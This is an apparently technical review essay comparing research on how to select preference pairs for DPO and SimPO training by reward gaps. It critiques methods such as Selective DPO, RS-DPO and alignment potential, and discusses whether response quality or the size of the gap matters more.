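The pairs with the lowest gaps gave the best result on three datasets and about matched the full dataset on UltraFeedback. They beat random pairs by 0.9 to 1.3 points. A win rate of 18 percent on 805 prompts has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so no single dataset provides much evidence, although the low-gap pairs led on all four.

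Qi and colleagues' comparison with Selective DPO is not entirely fair. Gao and colleagues kept half of UltraFeedback and warned that training on too small a share of easy pairs gives poor results, but Qi and colleagues kept only a tenth. They may also have tested a different version of the method. They describe it as choosing pairs with large policy gaps and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues' procedure uses validation loss and no external reward model.

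Qi and colleagues also trained reward models, starting from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, and tested them on RewardBench. The low-gap tenth had a larger advantage over random pairs on this test, between 1.3 and 4.0 points in overall score. It scored higher overall than the full dataset only on SHP. Across RewardBench's four categories and the overall score on each dataset, it beat the full dataset in 11 of 20 comparisons, or 55 percent, although the paper claims more than 67.5 percent.

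Reasoning was the weakest category. On Skywork, training on the tenth of pairs with the lowest gaps gave 61.4 percent accuracy on reasoning, against 63.4 for random pairs and 83.5 for the full dataset. On Chat-Hard, the low-gap pairs gave 77.9 percent, against 64.3 for random pairs, so selecting low gaps seems to change which skills the reward model learns.

### A gradient argument that leaves out negative gaps

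Qi and colleagues justify the method with the weight in the DPO gradient, σ(−g), which shrinks as the implicit gap g grows. The weight is 0.5 at a gap of zero and approaches 1 as the gap becomes more negative, as another of their equations shows, but they state that it is largest at zero. They then describe negative gaps as undesirable, because the model prefers the rejected response, and limit the argument to gaps of zero or more. Within that range, the smallest gap does have the largest weight.

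Their other argument uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about a pair. Let p = σ(g) be the probability that the model gives the chosen response of winning. The entropy is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Entropy is highest at p = 0.5, where the gap is zero, and equally low at gaps of +2 and −2. A rule based on entropy would choose the gaps closest to zero on either side, while one based on the gradient weight would choose the most negative gaps. The two rules agree only when every gap is zero or positive.

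The selection method has no such restriction. Qi and colleagues specify in a footnote that they use the signed value of the gap, not its absolute value. Their algorithm sorts the pairs in ascending order, so it chooses a pair with a gap of −2 before a pair with a gap of zero. They don't filter out negative gaps or report how many of the selected pairs have one.

The gradient argument has another weakness, because it applies to the policy in training, while Qi and colleagues calculate the gap with other models. At the first DPO step, every pair has the same weight, regardless of the gap calculated with other models. The full gradient also depends on how differently the two responses affect the policy. When the responses are nearly identical, their updates almost cancel, so even a large weight changes the policy little.

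### One ranking, read from opposite ends

The two studies would be easier to reconcile if Qi and colleagues selected near-ties and Gao and colleagues removed something else. The DPO loss shows that Gao and colleagues' hardest pairs are indeed something else. For an implicit gap g, the validation loss under a single model is

loss = −log σ(g) = log(1 + e⁻ᵍ).

At g = +2, the loss is log(1 + 0.135), or 0.13. At g = 0 it is log 2, or 0.69, and at g = −2 it is log(1 + 7.39), or 2.13. Because the loss falls as the gap rises, it is highest for inversions, the pairs in which the model gives the rejected response the higher reward, and intermediate for near-ties.

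| Implicit gap | Validation loss | Gradient weight | Entropy | Selective DPO | Qi and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.37 | Keeps first | Selects last |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | Between the two | Between the two |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.37 | Removes first | Selects first |

But Qi and colleagues rank by the signed gap, so their rule also puts inversions at one end and near-ties in the middle. If both rules used the same scoring model, Qi and colleagues would first select exactly the pairs that Gao and colleagues would first remove. The calculation therefore doesn't resolve the conflict between the two rules.

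Averaging the loss over three models changes the ranking slightly. If the three gaps are +2, 0 and −2, the average loss is 0.98, compared with 0.69 for a pair with three gaps of zero. Selective DPO therefore also treats a pair as harder when its scoring models give different gaps. With β = 0.01, a gap of 2 requires the two log-probability ratios to differ by 200, so most real losses are probably much closer to 0.69 than those in the table, though the order of the pairs stays the same.

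Even if Qi and colleagues had used absolute values, some conflict would remain, because Selective DPO also removes near-ties. If the scoring models rank the right response higher in more than half of the unseen pairs, the median gap is above zero. Keeping only the easier half then removes essentially all the inversions and the pairs with small positive gaps.

The number of inversions Qi and colleagues selected depends on how many pairs have negative gaps. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, plotted implicit gaps on UltraFeedback for a Mistral model trained with SimPO. The mean gap was 0.18, and the lowest tenth of pairs had gaps below −0.37, so all of them were inversions. SimPO's implicit reward differs from DPO's, so these figures are only a rough guide to the Llama model that Qi and colleagues used.

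Sun and colleagues reduce the influence of pairs with small implicit gaps instead of discarding them. Their method lowers SimPO's target gap for these pairs and raises it for pairs with large implicit gaps. Length-controlled win rates rose by 1.1 to 5.7 points across four models, a result that fits Gao and colleagues' advice better than the opposite advice.

Qi and colleagues' own results also suggest that the pairs with the lowest gaps are not the most useful. A reward model trained on the lowest 5 percent of SHP scored 62.8 percent on RewardBench, compared with 70.6 percent for the lowest 10 percent and 71.1 percent for the lowest 15 percent. Too little data probably doesn't explain the lower score, because 5 percent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, while only 6,100 low-gap pairs from UltraFeedback gave 73.3 percent. The pairs with the very lowest gaps may include many wrong labels, in which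 case the next few percent would supply most of the useful training. Training on a random 5 percent of SHP would have been a proper control.

Deng and colleagues' results count against selecting pairs with low implicit gaps, whether they are near-ties or inversions. Random pairs did better than both kinds on all three datasets. They beat pairs with gaps near zero by 3 to 6 points and pairs with the most negative gaps by much more.

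They also ran a test much like Qi and colleagues', training on a tenth of UltraFeedback and evaluating on AlpacaEval 2, but they chose the pairs with the largest implicit gaps. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.33 percent with these pairs, compared with 12.33 percent with random pairs and 17.32 percent with the full dataset. The 7.0-point lead over random pairs is about eight times what Qi and colleagues gained on the same dataset with the smallest gaps.

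The models used to compute the gaps may explain why Qi and colleagues' selection did no harm. Deng and colleagues scored pairs with a model trained on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset, and Gao and colleagues used models trained on half of it. A negative gap from such a model means the pair contradicts the preferences in the rest of the dataset. Qi and colleagues' model learned its preferences from other data, so a negative gap may only mean that those preferences differ from the dataset's. If its gaps are poor indicators of which labels are wrong, selecting the lowest tenth would be similar to selecting at random, which fits the small differences in the DPO results.

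This explanation fits the reward-model results less well, especially the 4.0-point lead over random pairs on Skywork. The selected Skywork responses were about 7 percent longer than average, but length can't account for the whole lead, since training on the longest tenth of pairs scored 73.0 percent and training on the pairs with the lowest gaps scored 75.9. Qi and colleagues got similar scores when they calculated the gaps with Gemma or Tulu models, but those models had also learned their preferences from other data. A more direct test would rank UltraFeedback with both Qi and colleagues' Llama model and Gao and colleagues' six copies, then train the same policy on the lowest tenth from each ranking.

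## A large gap for the reward model, a small gap for the policy: from RS-DPO to alignment potential

*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) selected response pairs that a reward model scored far apart. A few months later, *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) recommended pairs with only a small gap under the policy. In March 2025, Huang and colleagues combined the two rules in a single score, which is highest when the reward model's explicit gap is wide and the policy's implicit gap is narrow.

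### RS-DPO and the minimum explicit gap

Khaki and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 9,000 conversations, sampled 16 responses to each prompt, and scored them with a reward model of 6.9 billion parameters. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. RS-DPO keeps every pair for which

σ(explicit gap / τ) > η,

where η is a threshold and τ a temperature. With τ = 1 and η = 0.85, it keeps the pairs in which the chosen response has more than an 85 percent chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model. One prompt can supply dozens of pairs and another none, so the rule constructs pairs and selects them in the same step.

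Khaki and colleagues present the threshold and the temperature as two settings to explore, but they amount to one. Solving the inequality for the gap gives

explicit gap > τ log[η / (1 − η)],

so each combination of settings is just a minimum gap. The table sorts the runs on 10,300 prompts from the helpfulness part of HH by that minimum. The win rates come from 300 questions of the original AlpacaEval and have a standard error of about 2.5 points.

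| Pairs used | Minimum gap | Number of pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-DPO, η = 0.80, τ = 1 | 1.39 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.67 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85, τ = 0.8 | 1.39 | 63,796 | 5.31 | 77.33 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85, τ = 0.9 | 1.56 | 45,668 | 5.51 | 76.92 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85, τ = 1 | 1.73 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.17 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85, τ = 1.1 | 1.91 | 22,951 | 5.40 | 71.00 |
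| RS-DPO, η = 0.85, τ = 1.2 | 2.08 | 16,160 | 5.43 | 71.33 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.90, τ = 1 | 2.20 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.75 |
| Best versus worst of 16 | – | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.48 |
| Best versus random | – | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.00 |
| None (before DPO) | – | – | 5.12 | 60.20 |

The top two runs are nearly the same experiment, yet they differ by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval and 0.05 on MT-Bench, so differences of that size elsewhere in the table mean little. No minimum gap stands out on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, the win rate mostly rises as the minimum gap falls, the opposite of what one would expect if wider gaps were always better.

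But a lower minimum gap also lets in more pairs. Every run lasted four epochs, so the run with 63,938 pairs took five times as many training steps as the one with 12,795. Even the most permissive setting kept only about 5 percent of the 1.2 million possible pairs. RS-DPO therefore compares wide gaps with somewhat narrower ones and includes no run trained on near-ties.

The pattern was different for a second set of prompts, from the question-answering dataset WebGPT. With the same reward model, the win rate was 71.91 percent at η = 0.90, 74.92 percent at 0.85 and 67.56 percent at 0.80. At 0.80 the training set had grown to 70,510 pairs, and Khaki and colleagues suggest that so many pairs kept training from converging and that the added pairs were of lower quality.

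The RS-DPO paper cuts each RS-DPO dataset to one pair per prompt on average, to try to separate the effect of the gap from that of the number of pairs. It reports that RS-DPO maintained its MT-Bench performance and still beat the other methods. A comparison with a weaker reward model is less favourable to RS-DPO. At η = 0.85, RS-DPO had 11,458 WebGPT pairs, close to the 12,193 from best-versus-worst pairing. Both methods scored 5.24 on MT-Bench, and the difference on AlpacaEval, 72.33 against 69.17 percent, is smaller than its standard error. RS-DPO's advantage over best-versus-worst pairing is probably small when both use the same number of pairs.

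### Yang and colleagues on what to label

Yang and colleagues asked instead which pairs are worth paying people to label. Before labelling, there is no explicit gap to guide the choice, but the policy's probabilities are available without extra work from the annotators.

They trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, with fine-tuning and then DPO, so that the policy differed from its reference model and the implicit gaps weren't zero. The policy wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt. They used the reward model PairRM in place of human annotators. Because nobody had yet marked a response as chosen, "smallest" here means closest to zero in either direction, whereas Qi and colleagues later ranked labelled pairs by the signed gap.

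In one experiment, Yang and colleagues selected one pair for each prompt: the pair with the smallest gap, the pair with the largest, or the first two responses. In another, they took two arbitrary responses to every prompt and selected prompts by the size of the gap. In both experiments, the pairs with the smallest gaps gave the best policies and those with the largest gaps gave the worst. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2 prompts with PairRM, and used GPT-4 as a second judge to check that the policy hadn't just learned PairRM's quirks.

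In the experiment that selected among prompts, starting from the smallest gaps or the largest leads to the same full set of 20,000 pairs. Expanding from the 15,000 pairs with the smallest gaps to the full set added the 5,000 with the largest gaps, and the win rate dropped. Expanding from the 15,000 with the largest gaps added the 5,000 with the smallest, and the win rate rose. The pairs on which the policy already strongly favored one response seem to have done harm, not just used up part of the data budget.

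When Yang and colleagues took the pair with the policy's largest gap for each prompt, the policy and PairRM agreed on the better response 63.10 percent of the time. For the pairs with the smallest gaps, they agreed 55.04 percent of the time, only slightly above chance. So in more than a third of the pairs with the largest gaps, the policy strongly preferred the response that PairRM ranked lower. The policy should have a lot to learn from those pairs, but Yang and colleagues didn't train on them separately, so it isn't clear whether they helped while the rest hurt training.

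The advantage of small gaps lasted through three rounds of sampling, labelling and training, with 5,000 pairs per round. Policies trained on the smallest gaps kept improving, whereas those trained on random pairs improved for a round or two and then got worse. Yang and colleagues also tried using more of the labelling budget early or late. Using more of it early did better, by 13.49 to 12.05 percent with GPT-4 as the judge, though that is a small difference on 805 prompts.

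Using PairRM as the annotator probably makes the rule look better than it would with human annotators. PairRM labels a close pair as quickly as an obvious one, and because it also judges the results, its labels count as correct by definition. People take longer over close pairs and disagree about them more. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every label as costing the same.

Earlier work had advised the reverse. Yang and colleagues cite a method that selects pairs with large implicit gaps for labelling, on the argument that such pairs change the weights more when training starts from a base model with very little labelled data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* later tested that advice over several random seeds and concluded that selecting pairs at random was hard to improve on.

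### One pair, two verdicts

RS-DPO and the rule from Yang and colleagues don't directly contradict each other, because they measure different gaps. But one can still select a pair that the other rejects. Huang and colleagues give an example of such a pair, which has large gaps of both kinds and comes from the data that Meng and colleagues released for Google's Gemma-2-9B.

The prompt includes a short passage about Tabasco sauce and asks whether Tabasco and hot sauce are the same, to be answered with 0 for false or 1 for true. The chosen response is "0 (False)" with a brief explanation, and the rejected one is just "1". The reward model scored them 10.3 and 3.4, an explicit gap of 6.9. The policy's implicit rewards were −1.4 and −7.7, a gap of 6.3 in the same direction. A rule like RS-DPO's would keep this pair, but one like Yang and colleagues' would drop it.

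Huang and colleagues resolve the conflict by treating the explicit gap as the target for the implicit one, so the distance between them is the amount of learning left. They call the resulting score alignment potential:

score = |explicit gap| − |implicit gap|.

The Tabasco pair scores 6.9 − 6.3 = 0.6. The preference is clear, but the policy has little left to learn from it. A pair with the same explicit gap and an implicit gap of 0 would score 6.9.

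### The Zulu example and the price of absolute values

A more obvious formula would subtract the signed implicit gap, since DPO always pushes that gap upwards. Huang and colleagues rejected this version because of pairs like the mislabelled one from the same dataset. The prompt summarises the film *Zulu Dawn*, asks what Zulu soldiers are called, and requires "No answer" if the summary doesn't give the name. The summary doesn't give it, but the reward model scored the response "Impis" at 11.2 and the correct refusal at 5.0, so the wrong answer became the chosen response with an explicit gap of 6.2. The policy's implicit rewards were −8.9 for "Impis" and −3.4 for the refusal, a gap of −5.5 in favour of the right answer.

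With the signed gap, the pair scores 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average for that formula, so the mislabelled pair would be among the first selected. With absolute values, it scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, so it would probably be dropped.

| Pair | Explicit gap | Signed implicit gap | Signed formula | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabasco | 6.9 | +6.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
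| Zulu soldiers | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Sentence game | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Undecided policy (hypothetical) | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Huang and colleagues stretched the scale of these explicit gaps to match the implicit rewards. They say so for the Tabasco and sentence-game pairs, and it must be true of the Zulu pair too, because ArmoRM's raw scores for a single prompt typically differ by hundredths of a point. The 6.2 therefore can't be converted into a Bradley-Terry probability, so although the reward model was wrong, it didn't necessarily give its choice a 99.8 percent probability.

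Because the score uses absolute values, it doesn't distinguish pairs the policy ranks correctly from pairs it ranks incorrectly. If the reward model had been right about the Zulu pair and the policy wrong, the score would still be 0.7, and the pair would be dropped even though the policy badly needed the correction. A pair with an implicit gap of +5.5, which the policy has already learned, would also score 0.7. Under DPO, these two pairs would affect training very differently, with initial gradient weights of 0.996 for the first and 0.004 for the second if the gaps were DPO's own.

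The sentence-game pair is a milder example of the same flaw in the score. A user proposes taking turns making up sentences, and both responses cheerfully accept. Huang and colleagues give it as a case where the policy's preferences already match the data and no training is needed. But the implicit rewards are −3.7 for the chosen response and −2.9 for the rejected one, so the policy prefers the rejected response. This small disagreement is scored as agreement, though it matters little here because the two responses are almost equally good.

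Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which is usually right when the reward model and the policy strongly disagree. Huang and colleagues took the top tenth of pairs under each formula and asked GPT-4 to judge a sample of 1,000. GPT-4 agreed with the labels noticeably more often when the formula used absolute values. I would expect that from any filter that removes disputed pairs, because when two judges disagree, a third is less likely to side with either one in particular. The lower agreement rate confirms that the disputed labels are less reliable than average, but most of them could still be correct.

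The score also uses only differences between responses, so a pair of excellent responses can score the same as a pair of poor ones. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) makes this criticism of gap-based selection in general and adds the responses' average quality as a second criterion.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Huang and colleagues support their approach with a theorem that always training on the pair furthest from its target takes less than half as many updates as training on random pairs. The proof is short and shows how much the result depends on its setting.

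Each prompt has a fixed list of n possible responses, and the policy has a separate parameter for each. The reference model is uniform, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the true rewards. The learning rate is the best possible one for each pair, so a single update makes the pair's implicit gap equal to its true gap.

Call a response's error its implicit reward minus its true reward, and let V be the variance of the errors across the n responses. An update on two responses with errors a and b replaces both errors with their average, which lowers V by

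(a − b)² / 2n.

For a random pair, (a − b)² averages 2V, so V falls by V/n on average. The pair furthest from its target consists of the responses with the highest and lowest errors. The variance of any set of numbers is at most a quarter of the squared range, so for this pair (a − b)² is at least 4V, and V falls by at least 2V/n.

With ten responses, V is expected to fall by 10 percent per update for random pairs and by at least 20 percent for the furthest pair. Shrinking the typical error to a hundredth of its starting size means dividing V by 10,000, which takes about 87 updates at 10 percent and about 41 at 20 percent. In Huang and colleagues' simulations with ten responses, the furthest pair had a larger advantage, roughly a factor of six.

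Language models don't satisfy these conditions. All responses share the same weights, so an update on one pair alters the gaps of thousands of others. In the theorem, the sampler also reselects the furthest pair after every update, whereas the experiments select a subset once and train on it.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem uses a different measure from alignment potential. It measures a pair's distance from its target as |explicit gap − implicit gap|, keeping the sign of each gap. By that measure, the Zulu pair scores 11.7 and ranks near the top. That makes sense in the theorem, where the rewards are exact and any strong disagreement is the policy's mistake. Huang and colleagues say they left out their practical adjustments because the theoretical setting didn't need them. So the theorem supports a measure related to the signed formula they rejected, and gives no reason to take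 the absolute value of each gap separately.

### What the experiments subtract

Because DPO's implicit gaps are all zero before training, the practical version by Huang and colleagues also replaces DPO's reward with SimPO's, which is based on the average log-probability per token. A narrow implicit gap then means that the starting model predicts both responses about equally well per token. It doesn't reflect anything learned from preference training, which hasn't happened yet.

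This weakens the case for treating the explicit gap as a target for the implicit one. The claim that the two should end up equal comes from DPO's reward equation, which uses the total log-probability relative to a reference model. The equation no longer holds once that total is divided by the length of the response. The score is still a reasonable rule of thumb, but the difference between its two terms doesn't measure how much learning remains.

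Averages per token are also sensitive to very short answers. "Impis" and "1", a single word and a single digit, each have the lower implicit reward in their pair. One surprising token decides the average for such an answer, while a full sentence contains many predictable tokens that raise its average. The low reward for "Impis" may therefore reflect only the policy's tendency to answer in sentences, rather than any information that the answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues tried both versions of the gap and found that selecting by the length-normalised one gave slightly worse policies. When they picked the smallest gap for each prompt, the policies trained with length normalisation won 47.8 percent of comparisons against those trained without it.

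The constant β in SimPO's reward determines how much the implicit gap counts in the combined score, though it has no effect on a ranking by implicit gap alone. As β approaches zero, the combined score ranks pairs by explicit gap, and as β grows, it ranks them by smallest implicit gap. To control this weighting, Huang and colleagues divide each gap by its standard deviation across the dataset and multiply the implicit gap by a weight α, with candidate values of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 5.

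Huang and colleagues used different values of α in different experiments, including 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 5. If the two gaps are uncorrelated, the implicit gap accounts for α²/(1 + α²) of the variation in the score, which is 20 percent at α = 0.5, 50 percent at 1, 86 percent at 2.5 and 96 percent at 5. "Alignment potential" therefore ranges from mostly the explicit gap to almost entirely the implicit one.

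They say that α needs tuning and hope that later work can set it automatically. The rival rules have no such setting, so if they picked α by looking at benchmark results, they may have tested up to five versions of their score against one version of each rival. Even if all five values were equally good, and the results varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the five would on average score about 1.2 points higher than an equally good rule tested once.

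### Selecting the top 40 percent

In the cleanest test, Huang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing about 24,000 pairs, 40 percent of the total, from the datasets that Meng and colleagues released. They selected pairs by alignment potential, by largest explicit gap, by smallest implicit gap, or at random, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B with SimPO. They set α to 2.5.

Selection by alignment potential gave the best results on every benchmark. Compared with random selection, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma, and the Arena-Hard win rate by 4.7 and 7.1 points respectively. The Llama gain on AlpacaEval is small enough that tuning or chance could explain part of it, but this is less likely for the larger Gemma gains.

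The two simpler rules also beat random selection, so wide explicit gaps and narrow implicit gaps both seem to make a pair more useful for training on these data, which is the assumption behind the score. The selection methods ranked in the same order when Huang and colleagues labeled the Llama data with PairRM instead of ArmoRM, and when they trained Gemma with DPO instead of SimPO.

The score conflicts with Deng and colleagues' BeeS, which favours wide gaps of both kinds and also did well against random selection. But BeeS takes its implicit gaps from a small model with some preference training, while the score uses the average log-probabilities of an untrained policy, so wide implicit gaps could be better under the first measure and small ones under the second.

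### Adding pairs that the model generates itself

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues used the score to choose new data. They started with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with five responses to each, and paired the responses that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. Then they had the model rewrite the prompts into harder or different ones, built pairs for those in the same way, and added the 10,000 pairs with the highest alignment potential. The procedure adapts eva, an existing framework that selects by the explicit gap.

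One of the two comparisons added the 10,000 rewritten prompts with the largest explicit gaps, and the other added 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback prompts without any selection. The last column of the table comes from a variant that keeps eva's original order, selecting prompts by alignment potential before rewriting them. All figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Model and method | First 10,000 only | Plus ordinary prompts | Plus largest explicit gaps | Plus highest alignment potential | Selected before rewriting |
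|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 29.80 | 42.67 | 39.97 | 42.82 | 41.98 |
| Llama, SimPO | 28.45 | 35.75 | 41.12 | 43.76 | 42.75 |
| Gemma, DPO | 54.00 | 62.56 | 63.32 | 63.88 | 62.07 |
| Gemma, SimPO | 56.90 | 66.43 | 66.78 | 66.85 | 65.29 |

Most of the improvement came from using 20,000 pairs instead of 10,000, regardless of the source of the extra pairs. Alignment potential beat ordinary prompts by 8.0 points for Llama with SimPO, but by 1.3 points or less in the other three rows.

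The result for alignment potential is weakest for Llama with DPO, where rewriting, scoring and selecting gave a length-adjusted win rate of 42.82 percent, against 42.67 for adding more ordinary prompts. Selection by the explicit gap alone gave 39.97, worse than no selection. Longer answers probably explain most of alignment potential's larger lead in raw win rate, 45.00 against 41.67, since the lead nearly disappears with the length adjustment.

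The strong case, Llama with SimPO, has an unusually low baseline. With ordinary prompts, SimPO reached 35.75 percent and DPO reached 42.67 percent on the same data. Meng and colleagues, using the full dataset, found SimPO clearly ahead of DPO on this model. Some of the 8-point gain may therefore be due to a poor baseline run or to settings that didn't suit the smaller dataset.

On Arena-Hard, the gain from selection by alignment potential depended more on the training method than on the model. Alignment potential beat ordinary prompts by 6.1 points for Llama and 7.4 for Gemma with SimPO, but by only 0.4 and 0.2 with DPO. Selection by the explicit gap also helped with SimPO, by 4.1 and 7.5 points, and didn't help with DPO. Since the explicit gap doesn't use SimPO's own reward, as alignment potential does, the reason for the difference may be that the rewritten prompts themselves suit SimPO.

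The published comparisons can't test this, because none of them adds 10,000 rewritten prompts chosen at random. They also don't include a run that selects the rewritten prompts by the smallest implicit gap alone. This matters especially for the Llama rows, where Huang and colleagues set α to 5, so the combined score was already close to that simpler rule.

When selection came before rewriting, ordinary prompts did better than alignment potential in three of the four rows. Huang and colleagues describe this variant's results as better overall, which is true on Arena-Hard but not on the length-controlled measure. They point out that choosing good pairs and then rewriting their prompts doesn't guarantee good new pairs.

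Alignment potential beat the explicit gap in all eight comparisons across both variants, by 0.07 to 2.85 points. Several of these leads are negligible on their own, but their consistency is fair evidence that adding the implicit gap improves slightly on the explicit gap alone for this kind of data.

In a larger run with Gemma and SimPO, Huang and colleagues started from 20,000 prompts and selected 30,000 pairs from the original and rewritten data combined. The resulting model beat one trained on all of UltraFeedback, about 60,000 pairs, by 2.3 points on the length-controlled measure and 3.4 on Arena-Hard. They set α to 0.5, so four fifths of the variation in the score came from the explicit gap.

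## Whether the gap matters or the quality of the chosen response

Most ways of widening a reward gap also improve the chosen response. Suppose a researcher draws 20 responses per prompt instead of five and pairs the best with the worst. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the expected gap grows from 2.3 to 3.7 standard deviations, and half of that growth comes from the best response having a higher reward. If the trained model then improves, the cause could be the wider gap, the better chosen response or both.

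*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the chosen response matters far more than the gap. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) conclude nearly the reverse in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, because pairs of weak responses improved a stronger model. Both studies trained the Tulu-3-8B model that He and colleagues used in AIR, so a difference in starting models can't explain the disagreement.

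### Changing one response at a time

In the main experiment of *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, each prompt has five responses from existing datasets and Mistral models. A Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters sorts them into best, high, medium, low and worst. One series of runs fixes the best response as the chosen one and varies the rejected one, while the other fixes the worst response as the rejected one and varies the chosen one. Every run uses β = 0.1 and two epochs, and the scores are averages over three random seeds.

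The table covers the larger dataset, 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. The gaps are calculated from the average reward at each quality level. The last column averages four other tests: GSM8K, MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (explicit instructions such as word limits) and TruthfulQA (resistance to common misconceptions).

| Chosen / rejected | Average explicit gap | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Average of four other tests |
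|---|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best / low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best / medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best / high | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High / worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium / worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low / worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| None (before DPO) | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the quality of the chosen response matters more than the gap. Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points. Lowering the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9, even though it widened the gap more. Choosing the best response and rejecting a high one also scored 2.7 points higher than choosing a high one and rejecting the worst, with less than half the gap.

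On the other four tests, by contrast, the two effects were similar in size. Improving the chosen response added 2.9 points, and worsening the rejected one added 2.1. High-over-worst pairs did slightly better than best-over-low pairs. The paper reports no consistent trend as the rejected response gets worse, but on this dataset the scores for AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval rose at every step.

The smaller dataset, 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, supports the paper's conclusion more firmly. Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval score from 15.2 to 20.9 percent and the average of the other four tests from 63.1 to 65.5. Worsening the rejected response from high to worst raised these scores only from 19.6 to 20.9 and from 65.2 to 65.5.

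A further experiment used UltraFeedback's original answers and swapped rejected responses between datasets while keeping the chosen ones fixed. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 reward points raised the length-controlled win rate from 31.6 to 33.0 percent. In another dataset, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 points raised the win rate from 28.4 to 29.2 percent. By contrast, improving the chosen responses by 2.2 reward points while keeping the gap near 3.5 raised the win rate from 24.3 to 33.0 percent. The rejected responses also improved in that comparison, as they did in AIR's test of chosen scores, but the swaps suggest that this had little effect.

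The paper also estimates a larger effect of the gap, 3.0 to 4.6 points, from comparisons that it describes as holding chosen quality constant. But the chosen responses in the wide-gap datasets scored 0.6 and 1.4 reward points higher on average, so the swaps are the better test.

None of the tests with a fixed chosen response included near-ties, since their average gap never fell below 1.3 points. The results therefore fit the plateau that Xiao and colleagues found, where making the rejected response even worse changes little once it is clearly worse than the chosen one.

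For support, the paper cites earlier work by Khaki and colleagues as finding that best-versus-worst and best-versus-random pairing perform alike. On HH, the AlpacaEval difference was within sampling error, but best-versus-worst pairing did noticeably better on MT-Bench.

### What DPO learns from two sources of responses

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also has a theoretical argument for the importance of the chosen response. Let π_w be the distribution that the chosen responses come from and π_l the distribution that the rejected ones come from, and assume that the two draws are independent. For any two responses a and b, the data contain a as chosen and b as rejected with probability π_w(a)π_l(b), and the reverse with probability π_w(b)π_l(a). DPO fits the ratio of these two probabilities, so at the lowest possible loss,

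exp(implicit gap between a and b) = [π_w(a) / π_l(a)] / [π_w(b) / π_l(b)].

Substituting DPO's definition of the implicit gap and solving for the policy gives

π_DPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [π_w(y) / π_l(y)]^(1/β).

The paper infers that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π_DPO = π_w, so the policy learns to imitate the chosen responses. But the paper's experiments used β = 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power and can take the policy well beyond π_w.

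Under the formula, a policy can improve even when the chosen and rejected sources are both worse than it is. Suppose every response is either good or bad. The reference model writes good responses 60 percent of the time, the chosen source 40 percent and the rejected source 30 percent. Their odds of writing a good response are 1.5, 0.67 and 0.43 respectively. At β = 1, the trained policy's odds are 1.5 × 0.67 / 0.43 = 2.33, so it writes good responses 70 percent of the time. At β = 0.1 the figure exceeds 99 percent, though a real model would stop training long before it reached that optimum.

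Another theorem in the paper concerns a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates new rejected ones throughout training. While the implicit reward gaps are small, every pair has a gradient weight of about one half. The average gradient of a model's log-probability over its own samples is zero because the probabilities sum to one. The rejected responses therefore cancel out of the leading term, leaving ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a small penalty for moving away from the reference model.

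The experiments roughly agree. On UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate was 37.6 percent for the online version, 35.8 percent for plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and 36.5 percent for ordinary DPO on best-versus-worst pairs with the same chosen responses.

Fixed rejected responses seem to provide a benefit that barely shows up on AlpacaEval. On the four other tests, fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised the average from 65.0 to 68.1, while DPO on best-versus-worst pairs raised it to 71.2. Fine-tuning thus produced about half of DPO's gain, although it also used a higher learning rate.

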